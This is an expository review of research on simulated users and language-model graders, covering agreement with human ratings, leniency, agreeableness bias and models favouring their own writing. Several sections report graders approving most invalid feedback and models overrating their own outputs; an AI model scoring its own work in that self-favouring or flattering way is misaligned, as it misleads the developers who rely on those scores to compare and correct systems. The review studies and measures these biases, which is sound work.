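*Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique, August 2026), a study of simulated users with different personalities, found that models can agree with human readers more often than the readers agree with each other. Two people read each of 175 pairs of hotel or restaurant dialogues and chose the dialogue that the user would find more satisfying, or called it a tie. Two models, Gemma 4 and GPT-5-mini, did the same task.

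| Agreement | All ratings | Without ties |
|---|---|---|
| Between a model and a person | 59.0% | 76.3% |
| Between two people | 47.4% | 65.1% |

Ties explain many of the disagreements. People called a tie in 22% of their ratings, GPT-5-mini in 7.4% and Gemma 4 in 0.6%.

The models can agree with people more often than people agree with each other because individual people sometimes pick the less popular answer. Suppose each person independently picks the more popular answer with probability *p*. Two people then agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which equals 65.1% if *p* is about 0.775. A grader that always picked the more popular answer would agree with a person 77.5% of the time. The models agreed 76.3% of the time, so in clear cases they were nearly as good as a grader can be by this measure. But the "users" in these dialogues were models too, so both the people and the graders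 were guessing how someone else would feel, and there was no real user to say who was right.

Real users' ratings are much harder to predict. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used conversations in which 90 people planned trips, meals, gifts or courses of study with an assistant and rated a total of 6,474 replies. Scores from ordinary model graders had correlations of only 0.11 to 0.16 with these ratings. A grader given a summary of the person's earlier ratings and preferences reached 0.37.

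Reading the reply carefully may not have contributed much to that improvement. A simple method that reused the score from the most similar case in the person's history reached 0.35. Some people give a 5 for anything adequate and others almost never give one, and a grader can't learn this from a single conversation. The customer in the restaurant experiment had no rating history, so GPT-4 had to make up his standards as well as his budget.

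Ratings from programmers using a coding agent were about as hard to predict. In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2026) collected ratings from users of OpenHands, an open-source agent that writes and runs code. Users rated 1,747 sessions, about 5% of the total, and gave an average of 4.07 out of 5. Three language models read the full sessions and predicted the ratings, and their predictions had correlations of 0.14, 0.22 and 0.23 with the users' ratings. Simple statistical models using 15 features did slightly better, at 0.24 to 0.29. The most informative features were the mood of the user's messages and whether the agent had uploaded its code to the shared project.

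The language models also rated more harshly than the users, and OpenAI's o3 rarely gave a 5. Perhaps the models counted every failed command in the record, while the programmers mostly cared about whether the code worked in the end. These models, like the graders in Wang and colleagues' study, had not taken part in the conversations, so the results don't test self-scoring. But a simulated user also doesn't know what a particular person expected or how strictly that person rates.

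These studies suggest that the significance of a correlation with human ratings depends on who gave the ratings. A developer who compares a simulated user's scores only with ratings from people who read its dialogues will probably find good agreement, even if real customers would disagree with the scores.

### Which claims the scores can support

The evidence doesn't support relying on the score for a single dialogue. The correlations with users' own ratings are between 0.3 and 0.4 in the tests closest to self-scoring, and lower for the coding agent. Human disagreement partly explains these low correlations, but it doesn't make the score more useful for judging one dialogue. A company shouldn't use such a score to decide that a particular customer was unhappy.

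There is fairly good evidence that simulated users' scores agree with human ratings when averaged over groups of dialogues. With realistic user profiles and about 17 dialogues per group, the agreement was 0.70 to 0.77. A developer could reasonably use the averages to check whether an assistant is weaker on hard maths problems than on easy ones. However, the figures come from one study with two tasks, and the profiles may have made the agreement higher than it would be for a new assistant.

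How reliably a grader ranks two systems depends on how far apart they are in quality. *GAUGE* gives the clearest figures, though it compares the grader's scores with task success, not human ratings. A Claude grader scored 25 versions of assistants from six providers, and its ranking correlated at 0.94 with their actual success rates. The grader preferred the worse of two assistants less than 1% of the time when their success rates differed by at least 10 percentage points. For smaller differences, this rose to 31% (confidence interval 12% to 50%), compared with 50% for guessing.

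Close pairs are common in practice, making up 30% of all pairs in *GAUGE* and 55% of the pairs among the better half of the assistants. A developer who changes one line of a prompt is usually comparing two versions that are even closer. The grader in *GAUGE* could see the customer's goal and everything the assistant did out of the customer's view, so a simulated user that sees only the conversation may do worse.

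The scores a model gives its own dialogues are therefore good enough to catch a version that is broken or clearly worse, and to discard the weakest of many candidates. They are much less reliable for choosing between two good versions. They are least trustworthy in comparisons like the restaurant experiment, which had five dialogues per system, unless the controller made a very large difference.

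## Why simulated users rate too generously

Scores from simulated users are often too high as well as noisy, and averaging over more dialogues doesn't correct the upward bias. The simulated user may be easier to deal with than a real one, so the conversation really does go better. The grader may also score the conversation higher than a person would.

A developer can separate these two effects by having the same grader also score conversations that people held with the same assistant:

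score from simulation − score from people = (grader on simulated dialogues − grader on human dialogues) + (grader on human dialogues − people on human dialogues)

Suppose people rate their own conversations 3.6 on average, and the grader gives those same conversations 4.1 and the simulated ones 4.4. The total inflation is 0.8 points, of which 0.5 comes from the grader's leniency and 0.3 from the simulated conversations being easier. A stricter grader could remove only the 0.5.

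### Polite customers with all the details

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, studied both effects. They used τ-bench, a set of customer service tasks for an airline and an online shop. Each task has a written brief for the customer, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, and a program checks whether the company's database ends up in the right state. Normally a language model plays the customer. The researchers instead hired 451 people to play the customers, with three people for each of 165 tasks, and then had 31 models play the same customers. The assistant was always GPT-5.2.

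The models were much more polite and wordy than the people. GPT-4o used words like "please" or "thanks" in 49.0% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people. Only 1.0% of its turns had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's. In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier, and the assistant asks for a name, a postcode and, if possible, an order number. The person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273" and took eight turns to finish the task. GPT-4o gave the same details in full sentences, added that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns.

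The assistant succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, where its highest success rate was 77.8%, equivalent to about 23 more of the 165 tasks.

Politeness alone doesn't seem to explain this, however. Zhou and colleagues also compared success rates on tasks of similar difficulty. The rates for different groups of people differed by 8.1 percentage points on average. The rates for GPT-4o and people differed by 9.6 points, so by this measure GPT-4o was almost as good a substitute as another group of people, despite its politeness. For GPT-5.1 the difference was 17.2 points.

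How much easier simulated users are also depends on which people they replace. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used 18 of the shop tasks, chosen so that GPT-4o, playing both customer and assistant, had succeeded in half of its attempts overall. When people in the United States played the customer, the same assistant succeeded 45.2% of the time. The rate was 50.6% for speakers of Standard American English, so simulation did not inflate the average score for them. It was 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English, a dialect common among Black Americans, and an evaluation with simulated users would have hidden the gap between the two groups.

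In the same study, simulation underestimated the assistant on the hardest tasks. The assistant had failed all five attempts at these tasks with a simulated customer, but succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. Some of this gap must be due to chance, because Seshadri and colleagues sorted the tasks by difficulty using the same five attempts that they then compared with the human results. A task with no successes in five attempts may still have a true success rate of 10% or 20%.

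If an assistant succeeds less often with a simulated user than with people, that is not evidence on its own that the simulated user is realistic. Four of the models that Zhou and colleagues tested were small models that other researchers had trained specially to imitate users or to sound human. The assistant succeeded less often with each of the four than with people. Zhou and colleagues think this was because the models were bad at following a complicated brief, not because they were realistically difficult customers. One of them, UserLM-8B, sometimes began by introducing itself as a customer service agent. The four models also scored only 46.9 to 67.2 out of 100 on the researchers' index of overall fidelity, which combines behaviour, success rates and ratings. The best general model scored 76.0 and people scored 92.7.

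### Less friction, and fewer customers who leave

The people in these studies were also playing a role and had no real problem to solve. Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, used 1,000 conversations in which people brought their own tasks to a chatbot, from travel plans to job applications. They extracted the task from each conversation and gave it to seven simulated users. The real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while the six simulated users that relied on a prompt wrote between 309 and 2,102. Most of them made fewer language errors than people, and they gave much more positive feedback. With GPT-4o-mini as the user, about 45% of the feedback labels would have to change to match the distribution from real users.

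The simulated users all talked to GPT-4o-mini, whereas the real users had talked to other models, many of them older, so some of the extra praise may have been deserved. But only 6.7% of the feedback labels from UserLM, the seventh simulated user, would have to change, even though it talked to GPT-4o-mini too. Its training data included many real conversations from one of the two collections used for the comparison, which probably helped.

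Real customers can also lose interest and leave. In *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, Chen (2026) studied 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of whom eventually paid. At several points in a conversation, a model received the conversation so far and wrote the customer's next message. Another model rated the real and simulated messages on a five-step scale, from resisting the offer to deciding to buy.

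Simulated messages were 0.40 steps too close to buying for customers who never paid, but only 0.09 steps too close for those who later paid. Among the non-buyers, 25.1% of real messages expressed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones. The simulated customers rarely agreed to buy when the real ones hadn't. They kept considering the offer and asked about the price, while the real ones said they were busy and stopped replying. A sales agent would therefore seem more persuasive in simulation than it is.

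Chen also tried telling the model that the customer might be uninterested, curt or impatient. This cut the average bias to about a fifth, but the difference between buyers and non-buyers hardly changed (0.34 standard deviations instead of 0.38). Chen concludes that a better prompt can't solve the problem.

That seems too pessimistic, because even a perfect simulated user would seem too keen for customers who leave and too reluctant for customers who buy. It has only the earlier messages, and a customer who is about to lose interest may have given no sign of it yet. The simulated user can still be right on average, so for someone who wants an assistant's average score over many customers, the fall in the average bias is the more important result.

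### Objecting to different things

Simulated users aren't always more agreeable than people. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) uses real conversations in which a chatbot clearly agreed or disagreed with one of the user's opinions. Several models then wrote the user's next message. A model judged whether each message disputed what the chatbot said, and whether the chatbot was right. The table shows how often real users and GPT-6 Luna, the main simulated user, pushed back.

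| What the chatbot did | Real users | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreed with the user and was right | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Disagreed with the user and was wrong | 23.8% | 48.8% |
| Agreed with the user and was right | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| Agreed with the user and was wrong | 12.2% | 58.1% |

Real users mainly objected when the chatbot disagreed with them, while GPT-6 Luna mainly objected to the chatbot's errors, even if that meant contradicting the person it was simulating. In one conversation, the chatbot agreed with a user's mistaken theory about black holes. The real user then repeated the theory, while GPT-6 Luna explained what was wrong with it.

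Claude Opus 5.5 responded to disagreement about as much as people did, but pushed back roughly twice as often overall. Claude Haiku 4.5 pushed back slightly less than people. These results come from conversations with unusually clear agreement or disagreement, and Huang used models rather than people to label the messages.

If a simulated user's scores follow the same pattern, they may be too low for some assistants. A customer who wrongly believes a restaurant is open on Mondays will probably be pleased when the assistant agrees. A simulated customer that has the correct hours may object and give a low score, which would reflect the assistant's accuracy more fairly but be worse at predicting the real customer's satisfaction.

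### Why models stay helpful in the role

The usual explanation for the cooperative behaviour is that developers train language models to be helpful assistants, and a prompt to act as a customer doesn't fully override this training. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, looked for signs of this inside a model. They worked mainly with Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model, and with its activations, the numbers that a neural network computes at each layer while it processes text. Their method has four steps:

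1. They selected 720 real conversations between people and chatbots, covering 24 kinds of topic.
2. The model wrote two reflections on each conversation, one from the user's point of view and one from the assistant's.
3. The researchers recorded the activations at the start of each reflection and subtracted the assistant's from the user's. The average of these differences is the user role vector, **v**. Both reflections are about the same conversation, so the topic largely cancels out.
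4. They added this vector to the model's activations at one layer while it wrote new text, which is called steering. An activation **h** becomes **h** + *α*‖**h**‖**v**/‖**v**‖, where *α* sets the strength and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector.

Steering made the model write more like a user, even though the prompt didn't tell it to act as one. Another model rated how brief and informal its requests were and how gradually they gave information. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rose from 1.51 to 3.76 at the best layer with *α* = 0.3. Steering in the opposite direction lowered the average to 1.05 and produced long, formal instructions. The user role vector also pointed modestly away from most of the 20 assistant traits tested, including cooperativeness.

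Steering also made the model predict more often that a user would give up on a conversation. It predicted this in 48% of conversations without steering and 67% with *α* = 0.3, but it predicted the right moment in only about 4% to 6% of them at any strength.

When the model played a student in maths tutoring, strong steering exaggerated some behaviours. Real students expressed doubt in 33.7% of their messages and made mistakes in 9.7%, while the simulated student with *α* = 0.3 did so in 57.2% and 24.7%. Steering improved its similarity to real students from 2.61 to 2.73 out of 5, but a written profile of the student and an instruction to think first raised it to 3.43 without steering. Adding strong steering to a profile made the results worse, apparently because the general user style masked the individual student's traits.

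These results fit the explanation, since the user and assistant roles correspond to different directions in the model, and steering the model toward the user role makes it less like an assistant. They don't prove that training for helpfulness is the cause, which would require comparing the same model before and after that training. Jeong and colleagues also measured behaviour rather than satisfaction scores, so we don't know whether a steered model would rate an assistant less generously.

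Simulated users also rate too generously for simpler reasons. Chen points out that the instructions in τ-bench tell the simulated user to end the conversation only once its goal is met, so it isn't free to give up. A model is also given the whole brief and can write long messages without effort, while a person typing on a phone has good reason to keep messages to a few words.

### Can a better prompt produce a more difficult customer?

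The obvious remedy is to tell the model how real customers behave. Zhou and colleagues tried this with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks. In a persona prompt based on their own findings, they told the simulated user to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors.

| Measure | People | Standard prompt | Persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite turns | 11.0% | 44.0% | 28.0% |
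| Share of words in the first two turns | 32.0% | 43.0% | 38.0% |
| Turns expressing uncertainty | 6.0% | 7.0% | 13.0% |
| Turns containing a long dash | 1.7% | 59.0% | 73.0% |
| Turns expressing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Overall fidelity (0 to 100) | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The prompt made the simulated user less polite and slower to give information, as intended. But the simulated user expressed too much uncertainty and showed even less emotion than before, although the prompt had asked for frustration. Overall fidelity fell by 6.3 points.

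The fall depends partly on how the index treats rare behaviours. For each measure, it compares the model's rate *M* with the human rate *H* using the formula 2 × min(*M*, *H*)/(*M* + *H*) × 100. When the share of emotional turns drops from 1.3% to 0.7%, a difference of about one turn in 170, the score for that measure drops from 100 to 70. More seriously, the success rates also moved further from those with human users. Zhou and colleagues describe the test as a small initial experiment and don't conclude that prompting is hopeless.

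Repeatedly testing and revising personas has worked better. In *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 56.2 on the behavioural parts of the same index with its basic prompt and 55.2 with a first set of personas. After an automatic process revised the personas to be more human-like and varied, it scored 70.8, compared with 88.0 for people.

The persona also affects how much a simulated user complains. In *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026), simulated users tried out interfaces and recorded their thoughts. On average, 25% of the thoughts were negative when the model played a first-time user, and 15% when it played an experienced one.

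Simulated users can also be trained on real customers' conversations. Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026), in *ConvApparel*, had 897 people shop for clothes with either a good recommender or a deliberately unhelpful one, then trained a model only on the conversations with the good one. When paired with the unhelpful recommender, this model expressed more frustration and accepted fewer suggestions, much as real shoppers had. A simulated user that was only prompted adapted less realistically, even though its prompt told it to quit if it was too annoyed. However, a classifier could still tell nearly all of the trained model's conversations from real ones.

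### When the grader is generous

After each conversation, the people in Zhou and colleagues' study filled in a survey about the assistant, and models answered the same questions. Zhou and colleagues write that people and models rated "the same interactions", so the models apparently read the conversations that people had held. If so, the ratings differ because the graders differed, not because simulated users were easier to serve. This part of the study then doesn't test self-scoring either, because the grading models took no part in the conversations.

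The researchers analysed GPT-5.1 in detail and report generally similar results for other models. The questions had different numbers of answer options, so the table also gives each difference as a share of the distance between the lowest and highest option.

| Question | Possible answers | GPT-5.1 minus people | Share of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the assistant feel human-like? | 3 | +1.11 | 55% |
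| Would you use it again? | 5 | +0.83 | 21% |
| Overall performance | 5 | about +0.7 | 18% |
| Did it complete the task? | 5 | −0.15 | −4% |

The difference for human-likeness is very large for a scale with only "no", "partially" and "yes". GPT-5.1's average can't have been above "yes", so the people's average must have been below "partially". This may be partly because the chat window showed people some of the assistant's intermediate steps, which a few people found wordy. The assistant was also a GPT model, so GPT-5.1 may have given higher ratings to text that resembled its own.

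GPT-5.1 rated task completion slightly more strictly than people did, and it may have been right. People considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the database check. The check was probably wrong in some of these cases, since other researchers have found faults in τ-bench. But a customer can easily believe that a refund has gone through when it hasn't, just as the programmers working with Copilot believed its wrong answers. The answer options for task completion also don't form a proper scale, because one covers requests that the assistant correctly refused under company policy.

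Unlike GPT-5.1, the people had taken part in the conversation. Someone who has just typed an order number three times may be more annoyed than someone who reads about it afterwards. Meshi and colleagues could compare the two views because their shoppers had rated their own satisfaction at every turn. A model grader rated satisfaction with the good recommender higher, and frustration lower, than the shoppers had.

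But the grader's satisfaction scores agreed much more closely with those of people who had only read the conversations (Kendall's *τ* of 0.579) than with the shoppers' own ratings (0.165). The human readers' scores agreed no better with the shoppers' ratings (0.155). Some of the model's apparent generosity may therefore come from reading the conversations rather than taking part in them.

### Approving wrong answers

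When there is a right answer, a reader's point of view can't explain generous ratings. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models write feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. The same models then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid, and experts judged the feedback from six of the models. Most of the models approved more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. The researchers call this agreeableness bias.

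The bias is easy to miss because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. Suppose a grader approves 96% of valid answers and rejects 25% of invalid ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it approves 888 of the 925 valid ones and rejects about 19 of the 75 invalid ones, so about 907 of its decisions are correct. A developer who knew only that the grader was right 91% of the time might not realise that it approved three quarters of the invalid answers.

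The most critical grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rejected 53.5% of the invalid feedback, but it also approved the smallest share of the valid feedback, 83.8%, so it was partly stricter with everything. The study covers a single task and no models newer than 2025, but the task resembles grading an assistant's advice to a customer.

### Exceptions

Model graders aren't always generous. In *PsychAgent* (2026), Gemini 3 graded counselling dialogues using a detailed scoring guide, and its average score was only 0.022 points below one human rater's and 0.043 below another's. But compared with the first rater, it scored two of the counselling systems slightly higher and a third 0.170 points lower, which would distort a comparison between the systems.

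Models can also be stricter than people. In *Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale* (2025), a model and a qualified human grader marked 989 essay answers to finance exam questions, and the human gave 5.6 points more on average. In Li and colleagues' test of self-scoring, GPT-4 rated assistants' helpfulness lower than people did. The models that predicted programmers' ratings of a coding agent were also too harsh.

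No obvious rule covers all of these results. A detailed scoring guide probably helps, but marking answers as right or wrong doesn't guarantee strictness, since the models in Jain and colleagues' study approved most of the invalid feedback. The τ-bench results suggest that scores for the experience are more inflated than scores for the outcome. If so, satisfaction and flexibility would be the most doubtful of the four restaurant criteria, and accuracy less so. But this is a guess from one study, and the restaurant experiment used a much older model.

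### How generosity hides differences

Agreeableness bias doesn't raise all scores equally. It helps bad assistants more than good ones, which makes them look more alike. Let *g* be the share of an assistant's answers that are valid. The share that the grader approves is

*g* × (share of valid answers approved) + (1 − *g*) × (share of invalid answers approved)

With the grader from the example above, the approval rate is 0.96*g* + 0.75(1 − *g*), or 0.75 + 0.21*g*. An assistant with 92.5% valid answers gets an approval rate of about 94%, and one with 50% valid answers gets 85.5%, so a real difference of 42.5 percentage points shrinks to about 9. A difference of 5 points between two good assistants would shrink to about 1, which could easily be too small to distinguish from noise.

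Ratings that cluster at the top of a scale can also hide differences between systems, which is called a ceiling effect. In *ConVAWG* (2026), four model graders rated nine systems' simulated dialogues about violence against women and girls. Of the 171,155 ratings on a scale from 1 to 5, 57.5% were a 5 and 89.3% were at least a 4. High ratings alone don't prove leniency, since the dialogues may have been good. The full distributions were more informative than the averages. When the graders rated how human the dialogues seemed, the best system received a 5 for 50.7% of its dialogues, compared with 41.4% for GPT-5.2 with a direct prompt.

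In the restaurant experiment, the system with the controller averaged between 4.7 and 4.9 on three of the four criteria. Suppose people would have rated it 4.6 for flexibility and GPT-4 alone 4.0, and that GPT-4 as the grader tended to add 0.7 points. The weaker system would get 4.7, but the stronger one couldn't get more than 5, so a real lead of 0.6 would shrink to at most 0.3. Leniency could therefore have made the controller look less useful than it was.

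## Self-preference when the same model writes and grades

Self-preference is a separate problem from leniency. If people would give two assistants a 3.5 each, a grader that gives both a 4 is lenient. A grader shows self-preference if it gives a 4 to the assistant running on its own model and a 3.5 to the other. Many graders probably show both biases to some degree.

*Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) compares written feedback from teaching assistants and from a language model. When the model graded the feedback, it gave the teaching assistants' lower scores and its own higher scores than human raters did, which leniency alone can't explain.

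Without human raters, it is hard to tell self-preference from a deserved high score. If GPT-4 gives its own answers 4.6 on average and a weaker model's answers 3.9, its answers may just be 0.7 points better. To measure how much of that gap is self-preference, researchers need another estimate of quality, and any errors in that estimate carry over into the result. This is a large part of why published figures for self-preference differ so much.

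### A warning in the G-Eval paper

Liu and colleagues tested their own method, G-Eval, for this bias. They took pairs of news summaries, one by a freelance writer and one by GPT-3.5, that annotators had already compared. GPT-4 then scored all the summaries.

GPT-4 scored the GPT-3.5 summaries higher on average than the human ones, even in pairs where people preferred the human summary. The difference was small, with all the averages between 3.75 and 4. GPT-4's scores also partly followed people's opinions, since human summaries scored higher when people preferred them than when they didn't.

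However, the annotators barely agreed with each other. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.07, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Other annotators would have sorted many of the pairs differently, so the human summaries that these annotators preferred weren't reliably better. If GPT-3.5's summaries were slightly better overall, a fair grader could have produced the same pattern.

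Liu and colleagues also suggest that a model may use the same criteria for a good summary when it writes and when it grades. In their test, however, GPT-4 graded text by GPT-3.5, so the preference was for a related model's text rather than its own. The preference could also reflect a preference for machine-written text in general.

### Do models recognise their own writing?

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested whether models favour their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarised news articles from XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, two collections that also include human summaries.

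In a paired test, each model was shown its own summary and another one, and was asked to choose the better of the two (to measure self-preference) or the one it had written (to measure self-recognition). The researchers ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the model's probabilities. In an individual test, the model either rated a single summary from 1 to 5 or answered whether it had written that summary.

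GPT-4 distinguished its own summaries from others with 73.5% accuracy in the paired test. All three models tended to prefer their own summaries, most strongly when the alternative was written by a human. There were no human ratings to show which summaries were better, but in each pairing of models, the rates at which the two preferred their own summaries added up to more than 100%, so at least one was overrating itself. For example, if GPT-4 prefers its own summary in 70% of pairs and GPT-3.5 prefers its own in 60% of the same pairs, they can't both be right.

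Self-scoring, in which a model scores one dialogue at a time, is closer to the individual test, where the effects were weaker. Llama 2 gave similar ratings to summaries from every source. GPT-4 almost never identified a summary as its own. On average, it gave that answer a probability of about 4% for its own summaries and 20% for Llama 2's.

The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, training them further to pick out their own summaries. With 500 training articles, both models reached over 90% accuracy. The better a model recognised its summaries, the more strongly it preferred them, and the relationship was close to linear. It also held when the training articles came from one collection and the test articles from the other.

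The researchers checked whether the training had made the models write better summaries, which would deserve higher scores. Graders compared summaries from before and after the training, and their average preference for the new ones was 0.46, slightly below the neutral 0.5. The researchers also trained versions of the models on unrelated properties of the text, such as length and number of vowels, and these fell on the same line.

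Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove that recognition causes self-preference. The training also made the models more confident in their choices, which pushes both scores away from 0.5 and could by itself produce part of the correlation between them.

### Do graders prefer predictable text?

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose that graders favour text they find familiar, whoever wrote it. They measure familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable. For a text of *N* tokens, where *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gives to token *i* after reading the ones before it,

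perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, because the model generated it by choosing tokens to which it assigned high probability.

The researchers used conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two models. They sorted the pairs by the difference in perplexity and calculated how often the grader and people each preferred the first answer. Four of the six models favoured the more predictable (lower-perplexity) answer more strongly than people did. When the difference in perplexity was the same, most models' preferences changed little if one of the answers was their own.

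This explanation doesn't require a model to recognise its own writing, but the evidence for it has two problems. GPT-4, the model with the largest measured self-preference, wasn't tested because OpenAI did not provide the probabilities needed to calculate its perplexity. And one of the four models tested, oasst-pythia-12b, underrated its own answers, even though they were predictable to it and it favoured predictable text.

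An experiment on style gives the explanation some support. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, had a third model rewrite both answers in each pair in the same style. This reduced the self-preference of Llama-3.1-8B from 18.7 to 7.2 percentage points, which suggests that much of the preference was for wording. The remaining 7.2 points could come from the content or from imperfect rewriting.

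### Measures that allow for quality

Wataoka and colleagues calculated the size of the bias as the difference between two probabilities:

bias = P(grader chooses its own answer, if people preferred it) − P(grader chooses the other answer, if people preferred that one)

GPT-4 agreed with people in 1,852 of 1,960 cases (94.5%) when they preferred its own answer, but in 118 of 278 (42.4%) when they preferred the other answer. The difference between these rates gives a bias score of 0.52, the highest of eight models. Three of the models had negative scores.

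GPT-4 may well have favoured its own answers, but a measured bias of 0.52 can't establish that, because a perfectly fair grader could score even higher. Suppose GPT-4's answer is better in 950 of 1,000 pairs, and people choose the wrong answer 10% of the time. People then prefer GPT-4's answer in 860 pairs, close to the 88% in the real data. They prefer the other answer in 140 pairs, although GPT-4's answer is better in 95 of those. A grader that is always right agrees with people in 855 of the 860 pairs but in only 45 of the 140, so its measured bias is 0.67.

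Chen and colleagues compare overall win rates instead. A panel of other models decides which answer in each pair is better, and these decisions serve as the gold standard. Their DBG score, named after the difference between the biased and the gold judge, is

DBG = win rate the grader gives its own answers − win rate the gold standard gives those answers

In the example above, with people's choices as the gold standard, the fair grader's DBG score would be 95% − 86%, or 9 percentage points. That is still wrong, but much less so than 0.67 on a scale with a maximum of 1.

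The choice of measure can change which model seems biased. Chen and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B each answer the same 500 questions and then judge both sets of answers.

| Judge | Wins for Qwen | Wins for Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 52.3% | 47.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Gold standard | 54.5% | 45.5% |

The naive measure is the score a model gives its own answers minus the score it gives the other model's. This is 52.3 − 47.7 = 4.6 points for Qwen and 0 for Llama, so Qwen seems biased towards its own answers and Llama seems unbiased. The DBG score is 52.3 − 54.5 = −2.2 for Qwen and 50.0 − 45.5 = 4.5 for Llama. By this measure, Qwen scored its own answers slightly too low, and Llama scored its own too high by rating the two models equal when its answers were worse. With 500 questions, though, a two-point difference could easily be due to chance.

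The panel used as the gold standard is also imperfect. On 100 questions, it chose the same answer as human annotators 74% of the time, although the two gave the better model similar overall win rates (66% and 63%).

Chen and colleagues also model the bias mathematically, where *δ* is how much better the grader's own answer is than the other and *b* is the grader's bias towards its own. The grader chooses its own answer with probability σ(*δ* + *b*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), and the DBG score is the average of σ(*δ* + *b*) − σ(*δ*). If the answers are equally good (*δ* = 0), a bias of 0.4 raises the win rate from 50% to about 60%. If the grader's own answer is much better (*δ* = 3), the same bias raises it only from 95.3% to 96.8%. Self-preference therefore distorts close comparisons most, and those are where developers most need a reliable grader.

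### Separating a generous grader from a self-favouring one

Win rates come from choosing between two answers, whereas a simulated user usually gives a score. For scores, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, use a regression. In a slightly simplified form, it is

grader's score = *α* + *δ* + *β* × human score + *γ* × (1 if the text is the grader's own) + *λ* × (1 if a related model wrote it) + error

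*α* is a constant shared by all graders, and *δ* is how generous or strict this grader is overall (not the quality difference in Chen and colleagues' formula). *β* is how strongly the grader's scores follow the human ones. *γ* is its self-preference, and *λ* is its preference for other models from the same family, such as an older GPT model. The full version also allows for differences between criteria.

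In the researchers' illustration, *β* is 0.8, *γ* is 0.25 and the other terms are zero. If people score two answers at 0.5 each on a scale from 0 to 1, the grader gives another model's answer 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and its own answer 0.4 + 0.25 = 0.65.

The regression only works if the grader also scores other models' text. If graders score only their own answers, one that adds 0.1 to everything (*δ* = 0.1) gives the same scores as one that adds 0.1 only to its own text (*γ* = 0.1), and no number of human ratings can distinguish them.

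Spiliopoulou and colleagues collected answers to 596 prompts from nine models. Three trained people and the models rated each answer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers. The GPT and Claude models also favoured answers from other models in their own families. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) also cites a finding that graders favour models that function similarly to them.

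The effects were small, around 0.02 on a scale with a maximum of 1. But most scores were between 0.9 and 1, and 0.02 was about the difference between the scores of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The estimate also includes any preference of the grader that people don't share. If a model writes long answers and scores long answers higher than people do, the regression counts this as self-preference. Either way the model's score is too high, so the distinction hardly matters to a developer who wants a fair comparison.

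### Weak graders that seem to favour themselves

Small models have the strongest self-preference, as measured by the DBG score. Chen and colleagues report 41.7 points for the smallest Qwen2.5 model, which has 0.5 billion parameters, and 2.1 points for the 14-billion-parameter version.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, give a reason to doubt this. A model that answers a question badly is probably also bad at judging answers to that question, so it may choose its own answer just by guessing. They therefore compare two probabilities on the same question:

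excess = P(grader chooses its own poor answer over a better one) − P(grader chooses another model's poor answer over the same better one)

If the grader picks at random, both probabilities are about 50% and the excess is zero. The table shows results for Qwen2.5 models on AlpacaEval, the set of instructions Chen and colleagues used.

| Parameters | Probability of choosing its own worse answer | Excess, in percentage points |
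|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| 1.5 billion | 48.7% | −0.4 |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | −2.3 |
| 7 billion | 37.6% | 4.9 |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | 9.2 |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | 11.9 |

The smallest model judged answers no better than chance. Random choices would give every model a win rate of 50%, so if the smallest model's win rate under the gold standard is about 8%, its DBG score, the gap between the two, is about 42 points even without favouritism. The larger models chose their own worse answers less often, but when they did, favouritism was more often the reason.

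Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the self-preference that earlier methods measured exceeded this baseline. The largest excesses were on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, where Llama-3.3-70B exceeded the baseline by 23.3 points. The results were similar when the researchers compared only answers with the same mistake, so the excess doesn't just come from a model repeating its own error.

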